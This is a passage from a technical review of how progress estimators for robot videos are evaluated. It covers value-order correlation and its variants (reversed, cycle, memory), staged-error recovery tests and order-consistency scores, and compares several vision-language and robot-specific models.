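Timestamps are the most obvious way for a model to track time. Some VLMs receive them as text between the video frames, and a model could read progress straight from those numbers. Liu and colleagues removed the timestamps before testing TOPReward. The 32-billion-parameter version still scored 0.94 on VOC but only 0.25 on Cycle-VOC, which adds backward playback and gives zero to a predictor that only tracks elapsed time. Even without timestamps, the predictions tended to rise while the task was being undone. The remaining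 cues include the number of frames, and the model may also expect a robot video to end in success.

Chen and colleagues argue that TOPReward depends on more than a frame's position in the video. On 150 successful episodes, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, or typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The model clearly uses the instruction, but a score that added a bonus for matching the instruction to a steady rise over time would also pass this test. The test compares the level of the score across instructions, while VOC depends on how the score changes within a video.

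A model can also count time from position codes. Most of these models are transformers, a type of network with no built-in sense of order, so designers usually attach a code to each frame that gives its position. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found this risky for a small progress model trained on t/T labels, because the network could predict progress from the codes and ignore the images. But the model needs some sense of order to distinguish pulling from pushing, so *ReWiND* marks only the first frame, following GVL's use of the opening frame as an anchor.

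That stops the network from reading time directly but may not stop it from counting frames. If the network averages over all the frames it has received, the marked frame contributes 1/t of the average after t frames, and the network can compute t from that share. ReWiND's training also guards against counting by rewinding part of a video and lowering the labels to match. If a 300-frame video plays to frame 150 and then rewinds 50 frames, the input is 200 frames long but the final label is 100/300, or 0.33, so counting frames gives the wrong answer.

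Some of the clearest evidence that models can still count time comes from robot policies. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studied a policy that had to pick up and place a cube a set number of times and then press a button. The policy's memory held 32 frames spread evenly over the episode, each stamped with its time. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

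The policy succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, the policy succeeded in 16, all of which required only one repetition. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. Keeping the paused frames out of memory brought success back to within three episodes of the original level, so the extra failures came from storing those frames rather than from the pauses themselves.

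Zhang and An then changed the time stamps without changing the frames. Multiplying the stamps by 1.5 cut successes from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. Halving them made the robot do extra repetitions. This shows that the policy relied on the stamps, but a policy trained without them still succeeded only 21 times out of 50 with pauses, because idle frames took up places in memory that would otherwise have held frames of real work. A progress estimator that samples its history evenly over time could have the same weakness, although this experiment did not test one.

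In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to block several ways a model could count time. Their model learns to predict the seconds remaining until a task is complete. During training, it receives eight frames sampled at irregular intervals, so it can't rely on regular spacing, and the frames are sometimes shuffled. The part of the network that rates one frame also has no access to the parts that rate the others. GVL does the opposite and keeps earlier answers available for consistency. Huang and colleagues regard those answers as another shortcut, because a model can extend a run of values without looking at the next image.

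In Liu and colleagues' tests, the larger version of this model scored 0.74 on VOC and 0.83 on Cycle-VOC. It ordered successful videos less accurately than TOPReward, but responded far better when those videos ran backwards. Its training differs from TOPReward's in many other ways, including learning to predict negative steps between frames, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the defences.

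Some recent general-purpose models do well without shuffling. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol each prefix in chronological order, using separate requests so that it had no earlier answers to extend. They instructed it to keep credit for completed work and to lower the estimate if work was undone. It scored 0.99 on VOC and 0.96 on Cycle-VOC. The model, the prompt or the separate requests could explain the improvement over Ma and colleagues' unshuffled experiment, since all three differ. But the result shows that a model can read frames in order without treating the order as progress.

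## What does a high or low score on demonstrations establish?

Published VOC averages for robot datasets range from −1 to almost 1. A high average shows that an estimator tends to rate later frames higher in successful videos like those tested. A low average is harder to interpret, because the estimator, the camera and the robot's behaviour can each lower it.

### Scores on successful videos

Ma and colleagues first tested GVL on 1,000 videos, 20 from each of 50 public datasets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the VLM. Most scores were positive, and overall they were higher than LIV's.

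Those datasets consist mainly of short tasks for a single arm. The 250 two-armed household tasks were harder, and included folding a dress into eighths and removing three gears from a board one after another. More than 60% of the scores were positive, compared with about 50% for random predictions. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the share of positive scores to 90% and the median score from 0.12 to 0.37. A person completed the task in every video, so failed attempts can't explain the low scores.

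Budzianowski and colleagues ran the same method on 13 VLMs, using 50 videos from each of four public datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The openly available models reached about 60–70% of the best proprietary scores.

Public videos may be in a VLM's training data, so Budzianowski and colleagues also recorded two private datasets. Both show electronics assembly that needs sub-millimetre precision. A person does the assembly in one dataset, and two robot arms do it in the other. According to the OpenGVL leaderboard, every attempt succeeds. Without examples, the models scored at or below chance. With two solved examples, many still scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Because the tasks are unusually difficult and the datasets are private, we can't tell from the low scores how much prior exposure helps on public datasets.

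In Chen and colleagues' tests on 33 public datasets, the method used to extract a progress estimate mattered as much as the choice of VLM. With the same 8-billion-parameter VLM, GVL averaged 0.218 and TOPReward averaged 0.874. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL averaged 0.572 and TOPReward averaged 0.430. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format required by Google's interface lowered TOPReward's score.

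Two models trained specifically on robot video also score well. Zhai and colleagues' VLAC scored 0.97 on the robot dataset Bridge and 0.92 on another, DROID. The best version of Tan and colleagues' model averaged between 0.94 and 0.96 over seven datasets, depending on how they sampled the frames.

### Comparing scores from different papers

Three of these studies ran GVL without examples on some of the same public datasets, and the table compares their scores. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 20 videos per dataset, Budzianowski and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50, and Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20.

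| Dataset | GPT-4o, 20 videos | GPT-4o, 50 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU door opening | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Berkeley MVP | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| NYU Franka | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| CMU Stretch | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.33 | not tested |

GPT-4o's score on Berkeley MVP is half as high in the second study as in the first, while its score on NYU Franka is three times as high. As a result, GPT-4o scores higher on Berkeley MVP in the first study but higher on NYU Franka in the second. The choice of videos alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The studies also used different numbers of frames, and the companies may have updated the models between the experiments.

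Solved examples don't always improve scores. In Budzianowski and colleagues' study, two examples raised the largest Gemma 3 model's score from 0.64 to 0.82 on door opening but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.53 to 0.29 on NYU Franka.

The effect of frame sampling also varies by model. Tan and colleagues tested GVL and the 2-billion-parameter version of VLAC on key moments only, on extra frames between those moments, and on evenly spaced frames from the whole video. As sampling became denser, GVL's average fell from 0.20 to 0.13, while VLAC's rose from 0.24 to 0.33. They write that the older models tend to get worse with denser sampling, but their results show this only for GVL. VLAC's training included many pairs of frames about 0.2 seconds apart, which may help it with closely spaced frames.

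Some results carry over between laboratories. Zhai and colleagues report 0.75 for the small VLAC on DROID, and Tan and colleagues measured 0.50 to 0.69. But small differences in scores between papers are not good evidence that one estimator is better. Establishing that requires testing both on the same videos and frames, with a suitable prompt for each.

### New recordings and new tasks

Tan and colleagues tested their model on held-out videos, but all seven test datasets also supplied training data, so the robots and camera set-ups were familiar. The training labels came from each frame's position between hand-marked key moments, and VOC tests nearly the same thing. The model's high scores show that it can order new recordings from familiar sources, but not that it can do so for a new robot or an unfamiliar task.

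Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The table shows VOC for the 8-billion-parameter version, with and without one reference example.

| Dataset | Used in training | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | yes | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DROID | yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| RoboFAC, successful attempts | no | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| RT-1 | no | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Dobb-E | no | 0.47 | 0.74 |
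| RH20T | no | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| EgoDex | no | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The five unfamiliar datasets average 0.43 without an example and 0.71 with one. The lowest score is on EgoDex, which shows human hands instead of robots. Dobb-E is also unusual because its only camera is on the gripper. Tan and colleagues did train on EgoDex, and their best model scored 0.83 to 0.88 on it. The two models differ in other ways, but the gap suggests the videos contain enough information to recover most of the order.

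VLAC could get a perfect VOC without using the images, because it chains comparisons of frames taken in filming order. If it always answered "slightly closer to the goal", it would produce a rising curve. Zhai and colleagues also ran the videos backwards to check for this.

Neither GVL nor TOPReward uses robot-specific training, although the VLMs may have seen public robot videos. Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward on 497 successful videos from their new benchmark, where it averaged 0.942 with the 8-billion-parameter VLM, compared with 0.874 on the public datasets. The new tasks may be easier to order, but the result is no evidence that TOPReward depends on having seen the test videos before.

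### What a high score supports

VOC measures agreement with filming order, which is a proxy for progress according to *RoboValue*. Kendall's correlation is easier to interpret because, without ties, a correlation of τ means that a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of frame pairs are in the right order. Chen and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.858 between TOPReward and human annotations on their own videos, which corresponds to about 93% of pairs.

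The average does not show where the mistakes are. Two estimators can have the same VOC even if one mixes up neighbouring frames throughout a video, which may do little harm, and the other repeatedly gets the few frames around a grasp wrong.

Models with slightly different scores near the top of the scale can also differ greatly in other abilities. Tan and colleagues compared two versions of their larger model, one using a single camera and the other using several. With frames spaced evenly through the video, the single-camera version averaged 0.89 on VOC and the multi-camera version averaged 0.94.

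The researchers then used both versions to classify 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. A third of the attempts succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. The single-camera version classified 83.9% correctly and the multi-camera version 92.8%. The extra views help when the robot's hand hides an object.

Their classification rule also depends on the size of the estimates, which VOC does not measure. An attempt counts as successful only if the final estimate is above 0.8 and the average over the last third of the video is above 0.6. An estimator that rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 on a successful video has a VOC of 1, but the rule does not count the attempt as successful.

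### Using the same scores to judge the data

Ma and colleagues also use VOC to judge datasets. Among six large datasets scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro, RT-1 has the highest average, at 0.74, followed by Dobb-E at 0.53, Bridge at 0.51 and QT-Opt at 0.19. DROID averages −0.01, about what random predictions would produce. RoboNet has the lowest average, at −0.85, though refusals probably account for much of that.

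Ma and colleagues attribute the ranking to how the data was collected. People operated the robots in RT-1, Dobb-E and Bridge, and the cameras stayed in relatively fixed positions. QT-Opt and RoboNet contain scripted or random movements, which often don't advance a task. DROID shows household tasks, but many of the low-scoring videos they inspected had poor camera angles or an arm or objects that were largely hidden.

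These explanations are plausible, but the reasoning is partly circular. Ma and colleagues use the same 1,000 scores to evaluate both GVL and the datasets. They assume that most of the videos are good when they treat high scores as evidence for GVL, and that GVL is good when they treat low scores as evidence against the data. If GVL were bad at household scenes, DROID would get a low average however good its recordings were.

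Evidence other than the scores can help show whether a low score reflects poor data or an error by GVL. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which removing DROID from a large training mix improved the resulting robot model. This supports their concern about the dataset, although a dataset can be a poor fit for one training mix without being badly recorded. Their inspection of individual videos is also useful, but they describe only low-scoring ones, so it is unclear how often high-scoring videos have poor camera angles too.

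A high VOC is not sufficient for good data, as Budzianowski and colleagues note, since a tidy recording of the wrong task can score well. They also describe a high VOC as necessary, which is too strong because a weak estimator can give a good demonstration a low score.

### Separating the model, the camera and the behaviour

Running a different estimator on the same dataset is one way to find the cause of a low score. On DROID, GVL averaged −0.01, while the large VLAC averaged 0.92 and Tan and colleagues' best model reached 0.99. Some estimators can therefore recover the order of events from DROID's camera footage. But both newer models trained on DROID, and Tan and colleagues' model can use several cameras, so their scores don't show that the original view was adequate for an estimator that hadn't trained on the dataset.

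Chen and colleagues compared two estimators that had no robot-specific training. On a Stanford dataset recorded with a Kuka arm, GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.39 and TOPReward with an open VLM averaged 0.82. In Ma and colleagues' study, GVL averaged −0.74 on a CMU dataset with "exploration" in its name. Chen and colleagues include that dataset among their 33 high-quality ones, and both GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro and TOPReward with the open VLM averaged about 0.62 on it. Discarding these two datasets because of GVL's low scores would have removed videos that another estimator can order fairly well.

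Even within Ma and colleagues' study, some datasets score low with one VLM and high with another. D3Fields, a dataset from the University of Illinois, averaged −0.70 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.54 with GPT-4o. CMU Play Fusion averaged −0.34 and 0.42. Refusals and badly formatted answers count as −1, which probably explains part of the difference. RT-1 and Bridge scored above 0.5 with both VLMs, so their high ranking is more secure.

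RoboNet has no written task descriptions, and the large VLAC produced no valid correlation on it without an example. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as correct behaviour, since the model had no description of the task. With one example, the average correlation was 0.59, and a version trained without extra human video reached 0.76. At least some of the motion therefore has an order that an estimator can recover when given an example.

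A researcher can test how the camera affects the score by changing only the view and keeping the estimator and the attempt the same. Ma and colleagues had four camera views of every two-armed demonstration. Without examples, GVL worked best with the camera facing the table, probably because that camera's images most resemble ordinary photographs. The main results used the overhead camera, so the median of 0.12 partly reflects that choice. One solved example improved the scores from every view.

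The overhead camera worked especially poorly for small movements. With one solved example, scores averaged 0.57 for putting the bowl in the rack, but only 0.09 for opening a drawer and 0.19 for removing gears. Ma and colleagues say the overhead images lack the resolution to show progress on the last two tasks.

Testing the behaviour requires comparing different attempts with the same estimator, camera and instruction, as is done when VOC serves as a success detector.

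### VOC as a success detector

In Ma and colleagues' simulated tests, a robot policy made 1,000 attempts at each of six tasks, and about half succeeded. A VOC threshold of 0.5 correctly classified 71% of attempts as successes or failures when the VLM was given no examples, and 75% when it was given one. Asking the same VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded was 62% accurate, or 63% when the VLM reasoned in writing first.

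The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful attempts that the method accepted. For VOC with one example, it lists a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.70, but these two columns appear to be swapped. As printed, the results for the four methods imply success rates from 22% to 59% on the same data. If the columns are swapped, all four imply a rate between 48% and 50%, which matches the description of the policy. Swapping them also fits the paper's remark that direct questioning was biased towards answering "failure".

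On that reading, the solved example raised the share of successful attempts accepted from 71% to 85%. However, the method also accepted more of the failures with the example (about 34%) than without it (about 29%). Failed attempts had VOC scores spread roughly evenly from −1 to 1, so about a quarter of them should exceed 0.5, which is close to the 29% accepted without the example.

Some failed attempts can score high because VOC measures whether estimated progress rises over time, not whether it reaches completion. Suppose the robot carries the bowl to the rack but puts it down just outside. In a ten-frame recording, an accurate estimator's values rise from 0.1 to 0.8 over the first eight frames and stay at 0.8 for the last two. The VOC is 0.99, although the attempt failed.

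A robot that stalls early can also pass. Suppose predictions over 30 frames rise until frame 4 and then stay constant. With tied ranks averaged, the VOC is 0.52, just above the threshold. Small random variations in the predictions during the stall would break the ties and lower the expected score to about 0.27. But if the robot stalls halfway through, the expected score is still about 0.88 even with those variations. A better estimator doesn't solve this problem, because the predictions in these examples are accurate.

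A VOC threshold can also reject a successful attempt. Ma and colleagues expect failures to score low because repeated attempts produce many similar-looking frames that are hard to put in order. But a robot that drops the bowl, picks it up again and finishes the task also produces such frames, so its VOC can fall below the threshold.

VLAC's results on RoboFAC, which contains successful and failed attempts, show that ordering successes well and separating them from failures are different abilities. Without an example, the large model had an average VOC of 0.76 on successes and 0.30 on failures. The version trained without extra human video, given one example, averaged 0.86 on successes and 0.66 on failures. The second set-up looks better if only successful demonstrations are scored, but its gap between successes and failures is less than half as large.

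Chen and colleagues compared VOC with scores designed to detect completion, using 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. VOC from GVL reached 0.728. Their own completion score reached 0.939 with the same VLM and 0.965 with a larger one. That score combines the rise in evidence of completion from the start to the end of the video with the answer to a direct question about whether the robot finished. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to VOC because GVL works poorly with the smaller VLM, averaging a VOC of only 0.33 on successful attempts by the same type of robot.

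Some later papers use separate metrics for frame ordering and success detection. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) calculates VOC only on successful attempts without a retry. For success detection, it checks whether the final prediction exceeds 0.9. *ProcVLM* (2026) also restricts VOC to successful attempts and measures success detection separately. These choices make VOC easier to interpret, but someone must first label the outcome of each attempt, which is less convenient than a test that needs only frame order.

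*Robometer* computes the correlation with time over a short moving window and flags a failure when the correlation drops below a threshold. This can catch a stall that a whole-video score would miss, because progress before the window doesn't affect the result. However, a robot that pauses briefly before succeeding could trigger a false alarm.

### Finding problems in shared datasets

Budzianowski and colleagues use GVL to look for problems in robot data that people share online. They searched a collection of more than 13,000 datasets, far too many to watch in full. Scores take little effort to calculate, and a person can use low ones to find recordings worth checking.

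Several of the problems found were in the instructions. One dataset shows a toy excavator with the task "Dig grass and dump in dump truck", and the predictions often fall when they should rise. The instruction doesn't specify how much grass to move, so it is unclear when the task is half done or finished. Another instruction is to take out a vial and put it in "another pocket", although several pockets fit that description. These demonstrations may show exactly what the operator intended, but the text doesn't give an estimator enough information to judge them.

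A dataset of chess moves had two possible problems. The VLM seemed not to understand the instruction to move a piece from a red circle to a blue one, and lighting often obscured the view from the camera on the arm. The researchers suggest clearer instructions or better visual markers, but they could not have determined from the score alone which to change.

Comparing recordings within one dataset gives stronger evidence. In a set of 150 episodes, the VOC was high overall, but the progress curve for episode 93 differed sharply from the rest. The episodes share an estimator and a task, and the high scores on the others show that the estimator can usually follow that task. A likely explanation is therefore something unusual in episode 93, such as a failed attempt or a sensor fault, but a person has to watch the recording to find out.

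Budzianowski and colleagues present these as selected cases. They don't report how many good recordings the method flagged or how many bad ones it missed, so the results support using VOC to choose which recordings to inspect, but not to delete them automatically. Automatic deletion would be especially risky for demonstrations in which the operator makes a mistake and recovers, because these can score low yet may be the only ones that show a robot how to recover.

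## Do predictions fall when the task is undone, and hold when scenes repeat?

Playing a successful demonstration backwards can also test how an estimator handles lost progress. The bowl now leaves the rack and returns to the table, so predicted progress should fall. A clock predictor's output still rises, because time passes whichever way the video runs. The test uses the same videos as value-order correlation (VOC) and needs no extra labels.

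### Playing the video in reverse

Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC this way. They reversed the frames, added up the model's signed comparisons as usual, and measured how closely the resulting values followed the expected fall. This reverse-order correlation (VROC) is 1 when predictions fall throughout the reversed video and −1 when they rise throughout.

Comparing VOC with VROC shows whether a model is biased towards rising or falling predictions. A model that always judges the later frame closer to the goal scores 1 on VOC and −1 on VROC, and one that always judges it further away scores the opposite. Milder versions of both biases appear on EgoDex, the dataset of human hands. Without an example, the 8-billion-parameter version trained without extra human video scored 0.58 on VOC and −0.41 on VROC, so its predictions tended to rise whether the video played forward or in reverse. The 2-billion-parameter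 version scored 0.00 and 0.59, and 47% of its comparisons on the forward videos were negative. The larger model is well ahead on VOC alone, but the smaller one responds better to the direction of the video.

Zhai and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which they call VOC-F1:

VOC-F1 = 2 × VOC × VROC / (VOC + VROC)

When both scores are positive, their harmonic mean is closer to the lower one. Scores of 0.70 and 0.39, for example, give 0.50. But a harmonic mean makes little sense when one score is negative. The EgoDex scores of 0.58 and −0.41 give −2.8, although neither correlation can go below −1. A clock predictor's scores add up to zero, so its VOC-F1 is undefined. When the sum is near zero, the result is erratic. Scores of 0.9 and −0.8 give −14.4, while the slightly worse pair 0.8 and −0.9 gives +14.4. A plain average avoids this problem and gives 0.09 for the EgoDex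 scores.

VLAC's high VROC scores on familiar datasets, such as 0.99 on Bridge, also need careful interpretation because its training included every pair of frames in both orders, with opposite labels. The reversed test therefore measures something the model was trained directly to do, and a high score does not show that it would detect a dropped bowl.

### Forwards, then backwards

Liu and colleagues built their RoboValue benchmark, with 35 tasks and 2,792 test videos, around cases in which progress doesn't rise steadily with time. People operated the robots remotely in every video, including the failures. Besides expert demonstrations, the videos show uncorrected errors, recoveries that succeed or fail, repeated actions, and tasks done in different orders. Some videos use a different robot or change the lighting, surfaces and clutter. Scores in this section are for the standard robot and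 surroundings unless noted.

Cycle-VOC joins a demonstration to its reversed copy, so that the robot completes the task and then appears to undo it in one continuous video. The score is the average of two Spearman correlations:

Cycle-VOC = (ρ_forward + ρ_backward) / 2

Here ρ_forward correlates the predictions with rising progress in the first half, and ρ_backward correlates them with falling progress in the second. Liu and colleagues also call ρ_backward VROC. It is a harder test than using only the reversed video, because a model that uses history has the completed task in its input while it predicts progress for the backward half.

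A clock predictor scores 1 on the forward half and −1 on the backward half, so its Cycle-VOC is 0. A model that rates each image separately gives the same image the same value in both halves, so its two correlations are equal and its Cycle-VOC equals its VOC. LIV, which rates single images, scores 0.08 on both.

An estimator gains no advantage on Cycle-VOC by counting time, but it can still gain one by sorting images by appearance, because the backward half contains exactly the same images as the forward half.

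### When the same scene means different progress

Matching single images fails when a scene repeats. In one RoboValue task, the robot must press a button five times and return to a waiting position after each press. Suppose 11 frames alternate between the waiting position and a press, starting and ending with the robot waiting. A model that scores each frame separately can output only two values, and their correlation with time is exactly 0. For a higher correlation, its output must depend on how many presses came before.

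Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC on eight tasks in which scenes repeat, including striking a drum, seasoning skewers and entering a number on a keypad. A perfect single-image model can therefore score 1 on Cycle-VOC and 0 on Memory-VOC. A clock predictor does the opposite, because its output rises through every repetition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a high Memory-VOC alone does not show that a model uses history, so they pair it with Cycle-VOC.

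The drawer task shows why the pair is useful. The robot opens the bottom, middle and top drawers, then closes them in the opposite order. The closing half looks much like the opening half played backwards, but progress should keep rising because the instruction includes both. In a Cycle-VOC video, similar images show work being undone, so progress should fall. An estimator can get both right only if it uses the instruction.

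A predictor can do fairly well on both metrics by crudely combining two shortcuts, such as adding a single-image score between 0 and 1 to 1.9 times the fraction of the video that has elapsed. During backward playback, the image score falls by 1 and the time term rises by only 0.95, so the total falls and Cycle-VOC is 1. The same predictor scores 0.71 on the 11-frame button example. It scores lower on the drawers, at 0.64 with one frame for each change, because its output also falls as the drawers close.

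### Which models pass both tests

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for four artificial predictors and nine models. The linear predictor is the clock, and the oracle is a curve built from human annotations. RoboReward rates completion on a five-level scale. Flora, an open model from Nvidia, uses up to 64 frames of the video so far and was trained on both finished and partly completed tasks. None of these models received a demonstration of the task.

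| Predictor | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Backward half (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIV | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| TOPReward, 32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| RoboReward, 8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
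| RynnValue, 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | −0.25 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The last column assumes that the forward half scores the same as ordinary VOC. The backward half is then twice the Cycle-VOC minus the VOC, which for TOPReward is 2 × 0.253 − 0.936 = −0.43. The benchmark's leaderboard supports the assumption. Its progress score combines VOC, Memory-VOC and the backward half with published weights, and solving for TOPReward's backward half across all three test settings gives −0.23. Applying the formula to the averages for those settings also gives −0.23.

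TOPReward's Memory-VOC of 0.91 is weak evidence of memory given its low backward score, since the clock gets a Memory-VOC of 1. TOPReward's Cycle-VOC also varies widely between tasks. On making toast in simulation, it has a VOC of 0.97 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.04, much like a clock. On a stacking toy, its VOC is 0.99 and its Cycle-VOC is 0.89. Its average Cycle-VOC rises to 0.54 when a different robot performs the tasks.

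RoboReward's Cycle-VOC may be low for a different reason. Its backward score is close to zero, possibly because its coarse rating often stays the same after the task is completed. Cycle-VOC assigns zero to a half in which the estimate is constant, so it penalises a constant estimate less than one that keeps rising.

By contrast, Robometer and RynnValue respond well to backward playback but almost always fail on repeated scenes. Their eight-frame inputs are too short to show five presses with a release between each, which takes at least nine frames. But the frame limit cannot fully explain these failures, because the drawer task has only six steps, and Robometer still scores −0.32 on it and RynnValue −0.61. Their estimates probably fall as the drawers close, as they would if the robot were undoing its work.

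Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol do well on all three metrics. On the drawers they score 0.87 and 0.99, well above the mixture of shortcuts. GPT-6.1 Sol's prompt includes instructions on when to keep or remove credit, but the prompt alone does not explain its result. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon received the same prompt and the same kind of input but scored 0.56 and 0.52 on Memory-VOC.

### From reversed videos to real errors

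Backward playback differs from a real setback. Liu and colleagues note that a reversed video need not be physically possible. In one of their tasks, the robot tips a plate to pour three blocks into a box, so in reverse the blocks rise out of the box and land on the plate. A model may react to this impossible motion rather than to the loss of progress. For other tasks, such as moving a bowl, the reversed video can look natural.

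Even a natural-looking reversal is an unusually easy setback to detect, because it undoes the whole task smoothly, lasts as long as the original attempt, and repeats scenes from the forward half. A real error happens while time runs forwards, may last less than a second, and may leave a bowl on the floor, where it never ends up in a successful demonstration.

Liu and colleagues therefore also filmed staged errors. In one scenario, the robot must put four pens in a holder and the second pen slips before it goes in. The robot then does one of three things, and each continuation is a separate video, or branch:

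- In the continued-error branch, it makes the insertion movement with an empty gripper.
- In the successful-recovery branch, it picks up the pen and inserts it.
- In the failed-recovery branch, it tries to pick up the pen, fails, and then makes the empty insertion movement.

The recovery test checks the direction of the estimate in each annotated stage. The estimate should fall during the initial failure and should not rise while the error continues. It should rise during a recovery attempt, then keep rising if the attempt works and fall if it does not. A branch passes only if the estimate meets these conditions in every stage.

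Liu and colleagues compare all pairs of predictions within a stage to find the direction. They add up the changes from earlier to later predictions and divide by the sum of the absolute changes. Samples that represent more time get more weight. For three evenly spaced predictions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the changes are −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, so the result is −0.4/0.6 = −0.67, which indicates a fall. Unlike VOC, this measure depends on the size of each change as well as the order.

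Random predictions pass the continued-error branch about a quarter of the time because it has two stages, and each recovery branch about an eighth of the time because those have three. The average is 16.7%, and Liu and colleagues measured 16.8%. A clock predictor never passes because its estimate rises during the initial failure.

A separate test measures how accurately an estimator locates the start of a failure. The test filters out small reversals, finds the largest fall in the predictions, and takes the peak just before it as the estimated start. The error is the distance between the estimated and annotated starts, as a share of the video's length. If the predictions never fall, the estimator gets the largest error possible for that video.

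| Predictor | Continued error passed | Successful recovery passed | Failed recovery passed | Average passed | Location error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% (expected) | 13% (expected) | 13% (expected) | 17% | 32% |
| Linear | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| RoboReward, 8B | 4% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 32% |
| TOPReward, 32B | 11% | 24% | 13% | 16% | 37% |
| Robometer | 25% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
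| Flora | 17% | 36% | 26% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 43% | 32% | 33% | 30% |
| RoboFAC, 7B | 40% | 26% | 36% | 34% | 36% |

GPT-6.1 Sol orders successful videos almost perfectly and scores 0.96 on Cycle-VOC, but it passes only about a third of the branches. On continued errors, it does no better than random numbers. Its estimate falls in 54% to 66% of the initial failures, depending on the branch, and in 48% of the failed outcomes. It does better on successful recoveries, where its estimate rises 89% of the time. Robometer also does well on Cycle-VOC, but its estimate falls in only 49% to 57% of the initial failures, so detecting a complete reversal is evidently a poor guide to detecting these failures.

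RoboFAC, a model trained to answer questions about robot failures, shows the opposite combination. Its VOC is only 0.20, but it has the highest average pass rate of any model tested without a demonstration. A preview version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which received one demonstration, reached 39%. Someone choosing a failure monitor by VOC would have rejected RoboFAC early.

The location errors are large too. Flora has the smallest in the table, at 25% of the video, or 15 seconds in a one-minute recording, compared with 32% for random numbers. Some of these errors come from drops in the estimate elsewhere in the video rather than from a missed failure. In one example, RoboFAC's estimate drops near the true start of the failure but drops further during an earlier stretch of normal work, so the error is 45%.

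The recovery test assumes a particular definition of progress, so an estimator can be accurate by another definition and still fail. For example, an estimator might report the share of pens in the holder. If the second pen slips before insertion, that share correctly stays at a quarter, but the test requires a fall, and the estimator fails all three branches. The test also requires the estimate to rise during a recovery attempt that is about to fail, even though no condition of the task has changed. The oracle passes every branch because Liu and colleagues built it to fall to zero after any failure, even with a pen already in the holder. Some of the failed branches may therefore reflect a reasonable disagreement about what counts as progress, though this is a weaker defence of an estimate that rises after a recovery has failed.

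### Tasks without a single correct order

Wiping and stirring, the cases in Ma and colleagues' caveat about VOC, are difficult for different reasons. When a robot wipes a table, its arm keeps returning to the same place, but the table gets visibly cleaner, so an estimator can order the frames by the remaining dirt. Stirring may leave no visible trace. If the instruction is to stir for 30 seconds, elapsed time is the right measure of progress, and a clock predictor's perfect score is justified. If the instruction doesn't say how many times or how long to stir, it is unclear when the task is half done.

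RoboValue's repeated tasks avoid that ambiguity because instructions such as "press the button 5 times" specify how much work is required. Its Memory-VOC scores therefore provide little evidence about how estimators perform on open-ended wiping or stirring.

A task can also have several correct orders. To arrange a tea set, the robot places a cup, a teapot and its lid, a tea canister and a pair of tongs. The lid has to come after the teapot, but the other steps can go in any order. Completed steps still accumulate within any one video, so VOC remains meaningful. But Liu and colleagues calculate VOC on expert demonstrations, which all follow the same order for this task. An estimator could learn that a canister on its mat means the task is nearly finished and still score well. That estimator would then predict far too much progress if the robot placed the canister first.

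To test for this, Liu and colleagues recorded the tea set in 24 valid orders and compared how much credit an estimator gives the same step in each. They take the median credit for every step, then calculate G, the typical size of those medians, and D, the typical deviation from them:

Consistency = (G − D) / (G + D)

The score is 1 if every step gets the same credit in every order, 0 if the variation is as large as the credit itself, and negative if the variation is larger. Averaged over nine tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 0.67, Flora 0.51, TOPReward 0.38 and Robometer 0.32. The clock predictor scores 0.75, more than any of the models, because a step takes roughly the same time wherever it comes in the sequence. So consistency is informative only for an estimator that has already passed a test such as Cycle-VOC.

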